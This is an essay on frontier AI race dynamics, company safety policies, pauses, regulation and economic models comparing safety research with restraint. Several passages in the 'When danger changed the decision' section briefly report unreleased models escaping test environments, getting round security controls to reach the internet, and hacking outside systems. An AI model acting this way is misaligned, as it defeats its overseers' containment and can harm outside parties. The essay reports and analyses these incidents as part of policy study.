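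That May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety calling for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They could sign it and keep building AI without contradicting themselves because, unlike the letter, it did not call for restraint.

Investment grew afterwards. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta invested roughly $150 billion in 2023. Those four companies and SpaceX plan to invest up to $828 billion in 2026.

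In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed the statement, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. Thirteen months later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed a limit on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

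### What would make each company stop?

Anthropic published the first company policy on catastrophic AI risks in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The policies of the three leading American developers differ in what they promise:

| Policy | What would make the company stop | Would it stop alone? | If a rival is less careful |
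|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | It can't show that it has contained the catastrophic risk from a "highly capable" model | It promises to only while it has a clear lead | It makes no promise to delay, but may choose to |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It lacks safeguards for a model with "High" or "Critical" abilities | Yes, unless it changes its requirements | It may relax its requirements, under four conditions |
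| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | An internal body hasn't approved the safety case for a broad release | Yes, for a broad release | It warns that its security measures work fully only if others adopt them |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doing AI research has doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic promises to delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable one. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that the risk is contained. In that case, it would delay until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs.

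A developer in a stag hunt would reason similarly, holding back as long as the others do. But the first promise doesn't apply in a close race, and the second doesn't apply if even one rival is careless. The policy therefore doesn't commit Anthropic to delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is when delay would be most needed if the models of racing are right.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main thresholds. A model with "High" abilities needs safeguards before release. If a model reached "Critical", OpenAI would halt further development until it had worked out what safeguards were needed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the company hadn't yet settled those safeguards. The promise to halt is, on paper, the strongest of the three, although OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has reached the threshold.

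In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep stronger safeguards than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. In May 2026 OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach.

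How much danger a second careless system adds depends on the kind of danger. Suppose a rival's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the worry is that terrorists will use it to design a virus, a second system like it adds little, because they need only one. But if people might lose control of the system itself, the second system is a separate threat and raises the total risk to about 19%. OpenAI's clause is much easier to defend in the first case.

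Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) mainly covers the release of models. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, an internal governance body must approve a written safety case before any broad deployment. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the new version, found it better than the last but still dependent on the company's own judgment.

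### How Anthropic withdrew its promise

Until February 2026, Anthropic went further, describing its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The commitment always had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through successive versions. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

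Version 3.0 dropped the commitment. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic feared that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the company would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available before such studies could finish. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards were probably impossible for any single company to achieve alone, since a RAND report had found that protecting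 a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. They think that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They still prefer the new policy on balance, because they had doubted that the company would ever keep the old commitment. Less forgiving observers, whose views thezvi describes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that Anthropic had broken its word and that such promises were worthless.

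The episode is good evidence that competition affects what companies are willing to promise, but weaker evidence about what they will do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and said that the situation it feared, in which it stopped while careless rivals went ahead, hadn't yet arisen. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate, and seven months later it paused.

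### When danger changed the decision

In the same month as that clarification, Anthropic decided not to put a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale because it was much better at hacking computer systems than earlier models. It gave the model to selected organisations to let them find and repair weaknesses in their own software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. The delay lasted about two months, until Anthropic had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, as the company explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

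Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. If that estimate is right, customers still got a model of this class about five months earlier than the trend predicted, even after a two-month delay. The delay gave defenders a head start, and the safeguards were supposed to provide the remaining protection.

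OpenAI has paused training after safety failures. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the company paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety because an unreleased model had escaped from its closed test environment. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (The Korea Herald, 2026) described another pause in late September, after an internal model had got round security controls and reached the internet. That pause came amid more reports of AI systems acting without permission.

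Warnings alone seem to have had less effect. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal concerns months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

By then, the companies were talking openly about slowing down together. In September, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that agreement could be hard to reach. The next day Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower progress. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators access, democracies to agree on common standards and limits on the pace of AI, and governments to work with authoritarian states where possible. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's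 Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement between competitors.

At the end of November, Anthropic announced a delay of its own. It had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists the delay, which no incident had prompted, among several voluntary steps. The company wanted time to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend.

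*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the company had also postponed some releases and limited its own employees' use of one model while it improved its safeguards. It still released a new model, Claude Fable 5.2, the same month.

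*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up almost half of a three-month lead, but it is very little time for safety research. If research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, six weeks would lower a 20% risk to about 19.9%. Even if research removes half of the remaining risk each year, six weeks would lower it only to 18.5%. The transfer of staff may matter more, because Anthropic expects it to last indefinitely.

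The delay also comes before the new model exists, whereas Bostrom's calculations suggest that a pause is most useful afterwards, when researchers can study the system itself. Anthropic is also trying something closer to that. After training a model that advances the state of the art, the company will wait 14 days before using the model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days when a new model is significantly more powerful.

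These decisions look more like the race in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the strongest team gives up part of its lead to improve safety, than a race in which every rival rushes to deploy regardless of the danger. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's latest model first in November, so the company had a lead to give up. OpenAI had also paused after its own systems gave it a reason to, even though its model ranked second.

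### Can any law halt development?

American states mostly regulate AI developers by requiring them to publish what they are doing. The European Union can go further, but only over what companies offer in Europe:

| Law | Main duties for the largest developers | Power to stop a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | The European Commission can keep it off the EU market |
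| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | None |

The penalties vary too. In New York, a first violation can cost a company up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). OpenAI's revenue is running at about $50 billion a year, so it takes in that much in roughly ten minutes. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, which for OpenAI would be about $1.5 billion, enough to affect a decision about releasing a model.

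European officials can act quickly when they have the power. In 2023, Italy's privacy regulator got ChatGPT taken offline in Italy for about four weeks over its use of personal data. But a company shut out of Europe could keep training its models elsewhere. Even inside the EU, some lawyers think a research exemption means the law doesn't apply to testing before release, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). That argument may soon matter, because the Commission reportedly plans to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over systems that escaped from test environments.

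In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred companies from releasing a very large AI model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

Amodei now wants federal law to include speed limits on AI development, and has suggested that a federal centre for AI standards could decide when a pause is needed. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers pauses in training to limits on computing power, because a company can end a pause sooner by making its technology safer. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework by mid-January 2027 on the pace of AI research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

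### Washington and Beijing

The US government has mostly encouraged speed. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety in January 2025, and that July the White House published a strategy titled *Winning the Race*. In September 2026, after the escapes from test environments, Trump asked companies to regulate themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to internal controls, outside evaluators and oversight by their boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal obligations, as Kanchwala (2026) noted in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Amodei called it only a start.

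China's government also promotes AI. In 2025 it published a plan to spread the technology through most of the economy, and it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Since 2023 it has required many chatbots to pass a security assessment before companies offer them to the public. The rules are mostly about political content, but they let officials block a release.

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. During Xi's visit to the United States in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help in a crisis, but it doesn't let either country check whether the other is racing.

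Amodei considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

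Much of this disagreement is about how fast safety research can go. Amodei puts the American lead over China at 6 to 12 months at most. If research removed 50% of the remaining risk each year, cutting a risk by 90% would take more than three years, and at 20% a year it would take about ten. Unless safety research is extraordinarily productive, the lead is too short for a cut that large, and Lifland is right that a very low risk would need China's cooperation.

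### Voters and courts

Most Americans would like AI to develop more slowly. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of adults said development was too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said it was too slow. A September Quinnipiac poll found that 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

People who say progress is too fast may not accept the drawbacks of a delay, and voters who dislike AI may be thinking of jobs or electricity bills. Still, the issue has begun to affect elections. Johnson describes the November midterms as partly a backlash against AI, data centres and Silicon Valley's influence. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, had promised to make AI regulation a top priority if they won a majority, which they did. Public opinion may not push governments elsewhere the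 same way. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous.

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. As Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the groups rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity. If the case succeeded, it could stop that development, which no American AI law does. But judges would have to apply a law about business conduct to a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and an order against five companies wouldn't bind developers in China.

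### Does money slow AI more than danger does?

On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, fell 5.5%. Chip makers' shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), attributed the fall to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory would slow data centre construction. Fear of a catastrophe wasn't among the causes, except perhaps indirectly, by influencing voters.

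Investors could slow AI far more than any of the pauses did. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Its revenue covered a little less than half of its costs. If investors refused to cover the rest, OpenAI would eventually have to cut its spending by about half, however safe its models were. A fall in funding could also slow every developer at once, so no company would have to worry about falling behind.

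But investors haven't refused to fund AI companies yet. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, two weeks after the worst day of the sell-off, although its prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI postponed its share sale in September, saying it first wanted to be able to make confident decisions about safety, but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Lower share prices may reduce spending in 2027. So far, the loss of confidence has mainly cost shareholders money, whereas danger has interrupted the training of particular models.

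A funding shortage would also be a crude way to restrain AI companies. It would probably hurt safety teams along with everyone else, and it would end when investors regained confidence, whether or not the models had become any safer.

Investors don't always react badly when an AI company slows down for safety. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on the day it announced a six-week delay to model training. This suggests that shareholders didn't expect the delay to cost the company much, though the rise may be a coincidence, because rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down makes it harder to compete.

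### The race that nobody can observe

To measure how much all this has slowed AI, we would need to know how fast it would have advanced otherwise. AI has grown rapidly since 2023, but it might have grown faster without the warnings. A delay to one model also may not slow the whole field. In 2022 Anthropic held back the first version of its chatbot, Claude, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. Anthropic's restraint may have delayed it by a few months or not at all.

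The public record is also selective, because companies have good reason to announce delays that make them look responsible and to keep quiet about warnings they overruled. They may blame competition for choices they would have made for profit anyway.

Anthropic may face a harder choice in January, since Amodei has said it could extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Anthropic gives up fairly little by waiting six weeks while it holds the lead. If it kept waiting as its rivals overtook it, that would be much stronger evidence that concern about danger can outweigh competitive pressure.

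## Can making a technology safer speed it up?

Anthropic's safeguards made Claude Fable 5 less dangerous, but they also ended the company's two-month delay in selling a model of that class.

Mitigation can therefore raise the chance that a technology proceeds (P), or bring it forward, while lowering the conditional risk (p). This offsets some of the benefit, but is much less likely to offset all of it, especially if the technology was very likely to go ahead anyway.

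### Safer products sell better

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies AI to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. If the chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency bears the cost. Safety training makes such accidents rarer, so each sale costs the agency less and the agency sells more.

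When all the businesses are alike, each one's sales are proportional to 1 − c, where c is the cost of a sale as a share of the most any customer would pay. If fewer accidents cut c from 0.5 to 0.4, sales and use of the AI both rise by a fifth. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and a chatbot that rarely embarrasses its owner isn't necessarily less likely to escape human control.

One method that reduces these accidents is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them from the companies' safety teams, used the method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. They wanted a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down.

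By early 2022 OpenAI had applied RLHF to language models. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI then used RLHF to train ChatGPT, whose success in the winter of 2022–23 set off a commercial race. Developers could have made chatbots fairly useful without RLHF, by training them on well-written examples, so the safety researchers may have sped up the boom without being essential to it.

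More recent evidence suggests that people don't wait for AI to become reliable before using it, though more reliable tools might have spread even faster. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of software developers, 84% used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier, even though more of them distrusted the tools' accuracy (46%) than trusted it (33%).

### Spending the safety gain on speed

Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become safer, as a driver might go faster when wearing a seat belt. It usually cancels only part of the safety benefit. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model by Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and three colleagues in which competition can cancel the whole benefit. After a safety breakthrough, developers could build the same system with less risk, but the wish to beat their rivals pushes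 them towards building a more powerful system with the same risk as before.

Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race can show how this works. With five teams who know nobody's capability, a µ of 2 and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. Suppose a discovery now gives even a careless team a 0.2 chance of building a safe AI, and the team's own precautions, s, add to that. The gain from cutting corners still balances the loss when total safety is 0.4:

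s + 0.2 = µ/(e × n) = 0.4

Each team therefore halves its own precautions, from 0.4 to 0.2, and uses the saving to go faster. The chance of disaster stays at 60%. A discovery that provides more than 0.4 by itself does lower the risk, because the teams then have no precautions left to cut. If it provides 0.7, the chance of disaster falls to 30%.

Trager and colleagues' model has a similar limit, which they call the performance boundary. Developers at the boundary would find further performance gains too expensive, so a safety advance always lowers the risk. Reckless developers are probably already at the boundary. Fairly careful developers have more room to take more risks, so a small safety advance may not lower the risk they pose at all.

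But the result depends on what the discovery does. Suppose it halves the capability that a team gives up for each unit of safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team then gives up as much capability as before, but its safety doubles to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%. Research that reduces the capability lost to caution is therefore more promising in this model than research that makes carelessness less dangerous.

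*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to its model of a race, so the strongest competitor doesn't always win. In this model, races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to decide the winner. Competitors in these more dangerous races already take fewer precautions, so they have fewer to cut when a discovery makes the technology safer.

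*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) illustrates the size of the offset with a model of three companies racing to build AI that surpasses human scientists. In the baseline case, they put half of their computing into making AI more capable, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If safety research became 25% more productive and they kept to the same pace, the risk would fall to 63%. But each extra month of delay would now reduce the risk by less, so they raise the share of computing spent on capabilities to 61% and finish about a month sooner, and the risk falls only to 66%.

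Across the improvements Gan tries, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. The inputs are illustrative, so the exact percentages don't mean much, but the companies keep most of the benefit even though they are competing hard.

An experiment also gives some reason to expect a small offset. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%.

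Players made unsafe choices about as often when the maximum risk of a setback was 60% as when it was 90%. After the first round, the level of risk had no statistically significant effect. A rival's behaviour mattered much more, since the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the rival had just made one. If people barely respond to the size of a risk, making it smaller shouldn't make them much more reckless. However, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and players had far less at stake than a company or country would in a real race.

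### When danger was the reason to hold back

Mitigation affects two rivals who are already racing very differently from two who are holding back. In the worked example, the prize is 100 and each side loses 1,000 in a catastrophe. Raising the chance that the technology is safe from 0.8 to 0.9 halves each side's expected loss from catastrophe, from 200 to 100, but raises the advantage of leading only from 70 to 80.

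If the rivals were going to race anyway, this is a large improvement, because each loses 60 on average instead of 165. It makes racing only slightly more tempting. By Tan's formula, the smallest prize worth racing for falls from 12.5 to 11.1.

Now suppose both rivals were holding back. Mutual restraint is stable only while the chance of safety is below about 0.918, which means a conditional risk above about 8.2%. At 0.92, a rival expects to gain 2 by deploying alone, so both deploy. Each then expects to lose 39 instead of nothing, and the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 8%. The rivals come out ahead only once the chance of safety passes about 0.957. At that point, everyone else still faces a risk of about 4% that they didn't face before.

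In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find a similar jump when two states can deploy either the most powerful version of a technology they can build or a weaker, safer one. In one example, a state thinks losing the race is 30% as bad as a disaster. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time someone deploys it, neither state deploys anything while one is ahead, and both use the weaker version if they draw level. If the chance is below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have.

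On their numbers, cutting that chance from 21% to 16% raises the overall risk of disaster from about 4% to about 17%. Even if the most powerful version became as safe as the weaker one, the overall risk would still be about 5%. States that were more hostile would already be using powerful versions at higher levels of risk, so making those versions safer is more likely to help.

Modeling Cooperation thinks a net increase in risk is highly unlikely in practice. In the model it presents, net risk rises only if the advance works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides the winner. Stafford and colleagues get their large jumps partly because states have only a few versions to choose from. But real companies also make some all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to release a model.

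The type of mitigation also matters in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause while safety knowledge advances steadily. A disaster can happen only when the leading firm is ahead of that knowledge. Making disasters less likely in that situation favours racing, but faster safety progress favours restraint because firms that keep pace with safety knowledge then give up less growth.

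Suppose a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 with its own progress and shrink at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and the rate of disaster is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety knowledge. If safety knowledge advances at half the top speed of development, the firms can't sustain a safe pace when the rate of disaster is below 0.5, and a permanent race isn't stable when it is above 1. If safety knowledge advances at four-fifths of the top speed, these limits fall to 0.2 and 0.4. With a disaster rate of 0.45, the firms race in the first case but can keep to a safe pace in the second.

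### How safety work slows development

Safety work uses people and computing that could have made the technology more capable. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) calls this loss the "safety tax". Anthropic, for example, is moving staff from building models to safety and security.

Testing takes time too, and the results may cause further delay, as when OpenAI paused training after a model escaped. Evidence of danger can also lead to new rules, or persuade an optimistic rival that going ahead isn't worth the risk.

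Better safety research may even give developers a reason to slow down. In Gan's model, if safety research is three-quarters as productive as in the main case, the companies put 95% of their computing into more capable AI, the most the model allows, because waiting would achieve too little. The risk is then 89%. In the main case they put in 50%, and the risk is 75%. Improving very unproductive safety research therefore slows the race in this model, but improving it further speeds the race up.

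### How large would the offset have to be?

Total risk is P × p, where P is the probability that the technology is built and p is the probability that it causes an existential catastrophe if built. Mitigation raises total risk only if P grows by a larger factor than p shrinks. For example, halving p raises total risk only if P more than doubles, which is impossible if P was already above 50%. If P is 95%, any mitigation that reduces p by more than 5% of its value lowers total risk, even if it makes development certain.

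The danger is greatest when a small safety improvement leads developers to deploy a technology they would otherwise probably have held back. In the two-rival example, cutting p from 10% to 8% makes both sides deploy. If there was a 50% chance that they would otherwise have held back, the total risk rises from 5% to 8%. If that chance was below 20%, the improvement still lowers the total risk.

This leaves out the cost of getting the technology sooner, which is that safety researchers have less time. How much that matters depends on how quickly they were making progress:

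| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Speed-up that cancels a 10% cut in risk | Speed-up that cancels a 50% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1 years | 13.5 years |
| 20% | 5.7 months | 3.1 years |
| 50% | 1.8 months | 1 year |

Suppose RLHF brought powerful AI forward by a year, and safety research would have removed 5% of the remaining risk in that extra year. RLHF then did more good than harm as long as it lowered the risk by more than 5%. If the research would have halved the risk, RLHF would have had to cut it by more than half.

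## How should effort be divided between safety and restraint?

Donors, governments and researchers who want to reduce the danger from AI can put resources into making it safer, which lowers the conditional risk (p), or into slowing or stopping it, which lowers the chance of proceeding (P). Safety work has a clear advantage when the risk is fairly low and the technology is almost certain to be built. That advantage shrinks as the risk rises, and a delay that gives safety researchers more time can be worthwhile even at a modest risk.

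### A simple comparison

Let B be the value of a technology that goes well and L the loss if it causes a catastrophe, and count no development as zero. The expected value is:

P × [(1 − p)B − pL]

Lowering p by a small amount is worth P(B + L) times that amount, because people avoid the loss and also get the benefits. Lowering P is worth pL − (1 − p)B times the change, which can be negative because stopping a technology that would probably have gone well also gives up its benefits.

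Suppose, as an illustration, that the chance the technology is built (P) is 0.95, the loss from a catastrophe (L) is 100, and the benefit if the technology is built safely (B) is 5. Lowering the chance of catastrophe if it is built (p) is then worth 0.95 × 105, or 99.75 per unit. If p is 0.10, lowering P is worth 10 − 4.5, or 5.5 per unit, so a one-point cut in p is worth as much as a cut of about 18 points in P. If p is 0.60, lowering P is worth 60 − 2, or 58 per unit, so a one-point cut in p is worth only as much as a cut of about 1.7 points in P.

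The comparison becomes simpler with the planner's threshold, T, which is the highest risk at which going ahead is worthwhile. Here T is B/(B + L), or 4.8%, close to the 4.9% that Jones found for faster growth when γ is 2. A one-point cut in p is worth this many points of P:

P/(p − T)

| Highest acceptable risk (T) | If p is 10% | If p is 35% | If p is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0% | 9.5 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
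| 4.8% | 18 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| 29% | Restraint does harm | 16 | 3.1 |

The ratio of 18 to 1 makes safety work look better than it is because it compares cuts of one percentage point, which is a tenth of a 10% risk but only about a hundredth of a 95% chance of proceeding. Cutting the risk, p, by a tenth is worth as much as cutting the chance of proceeding, P, by about a fifth. If the risk is 60%, cutting it by a tenth is worth as much as cutting P by about 11%.

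Someone unsure about the risk should use the average of the values they consider possible, not the most likely one. If they think p is equally likely to be 10% or 60%, they should use 35%. A one-point cut in p is then worth about as much as a three-point cut in P. A small chance that the technology is extremely dangerous can therefore make restraint much more valuable.

The formula treats restraint as preventing the technology for good, and it ignores any effect that safety work has on the chance of proceeding.

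### What can the money change?

If $100 million of safety research would lower a 10% risk by 0.01 percentage points, spending the same money on restraint would be better only if it lowered P by more than 0.18 percentage points. Nobody has good measurements of either effect.

Diminishing returns favor funding both. Suppose that doubling either budget would cut the probability it targets by the same proportion. The best split would then give safety about two-thirds of the money if the risk p is near 10%, and close to half if p is near 60%. But if money for restraint worked only a tenth as well, safety should get more than 90% in both cases. The best split can therefore depend more on how well each kind of spending works than on whether the risk is 10% or 60%.

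Neglectedness, or how little others already spend, matters for the same reason. The next dollar should go to whichever side has less than its best share. Donors expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026, but that figure includes money for both sides, so it doesn't show which one is underfunded.

Most published cost-effectiveness estimates start from a guess about how much the money achieves. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill assumed that AI has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. Multiplying the two minimums gives a reduction of 0.001 percentage points. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, that would save 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each.

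Greaves and MacAskill meant both numbers to be cautious. The 0.1% is far below most experts' estimates, but the 1% is harder to defend because there is no record of how many catastrophes a given amount of research prevents. If the true figure were a hundred times lower, the cost would be $1.25 million per life, still good value by the standards of rich countries. An estimate for policy work also requires guessing the chance that a campaign changes what governments or companies do.

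### Is the pace really fixed?

The best argument for putting safety ahead of restraint is that safety researchers can make progress without anyone's permission. They can publish a method that any developer can use, whereas a campaign for restraint must overcome companies that plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Some people who would like to shut down AI development work on safety instead because they think a shutdown is unlikely.

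This argument is strong, but people often support it with a weaker one. A company may correctly believe that its own withdrawal would hardly matter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Elon Musk has indicated he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. Even when a company is right about its own withdrawal, it doesn't follow that nobody can change the outcome.

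Suppose P would fall from 95% to 94% if only one of the three leading developers stopped, but to 50% if all three did. Each could truthfully say that stopping alone would make little difference. But a campaign with a 2% chance of getting all three to stop would lower P by 0.9 points on average (2% of 45), nearly as much as a campaign certain to stop one of them.

Even though all three developers could stop, a particular donation helps only if it makes an agreement more likely.

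Safety work also has to be judged against what would have happened without it. Ord warns in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that an apparently lasting improvement may only bring forward something that would have happened anyway. People invented agriculture independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first to do it probably only made it happen sooner. Similarly, if another team would have found the same safety method a year later, the first team has gained only a year. That year matters a great deal if someone builds a dangerous system during it, but hardly at all otherwise.

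Efforts at restraint will usually fail, but a small chance of a large change can still be worth paying for. Suppose a $100 million campaign has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning a ten-year delay, and safety research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. The delay would lower a 10% risk to 6%, so the campaign would cut the risk by 0.004 percentage points on average. At Greaves and MacAskill's rate, $100 million of safety work would cut it by only 0.0001 points. The 1 in 1,000 chance is invented and their rate is deliberately low, so this example doesn't show that campaigning is 40 times better.

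*On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead, 2013) relies on similar reasoning. But a theory that always accepts smaller chances of larger benefits can end up preferring any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however tiny, to a certain but finite benefit, which Beckstead calls fanaticism. Beckstead has no solution to it, because rejecting fanaticism conflicts with other principles that seem obvious. A chance of 1 in 1,000 is far less extreme, since people routinely insure themselves against less likely events.

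### The case for a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think safety work can't succeed in time. They argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. On the book's website, in *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, they say that getting AI to do what its operators intend would normally take a lot of trial and error, but that the first serious error with superintelligence could leave no chance to try again. In The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, Yudkowsky calls anything less than a treaty that shuts development down "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death".

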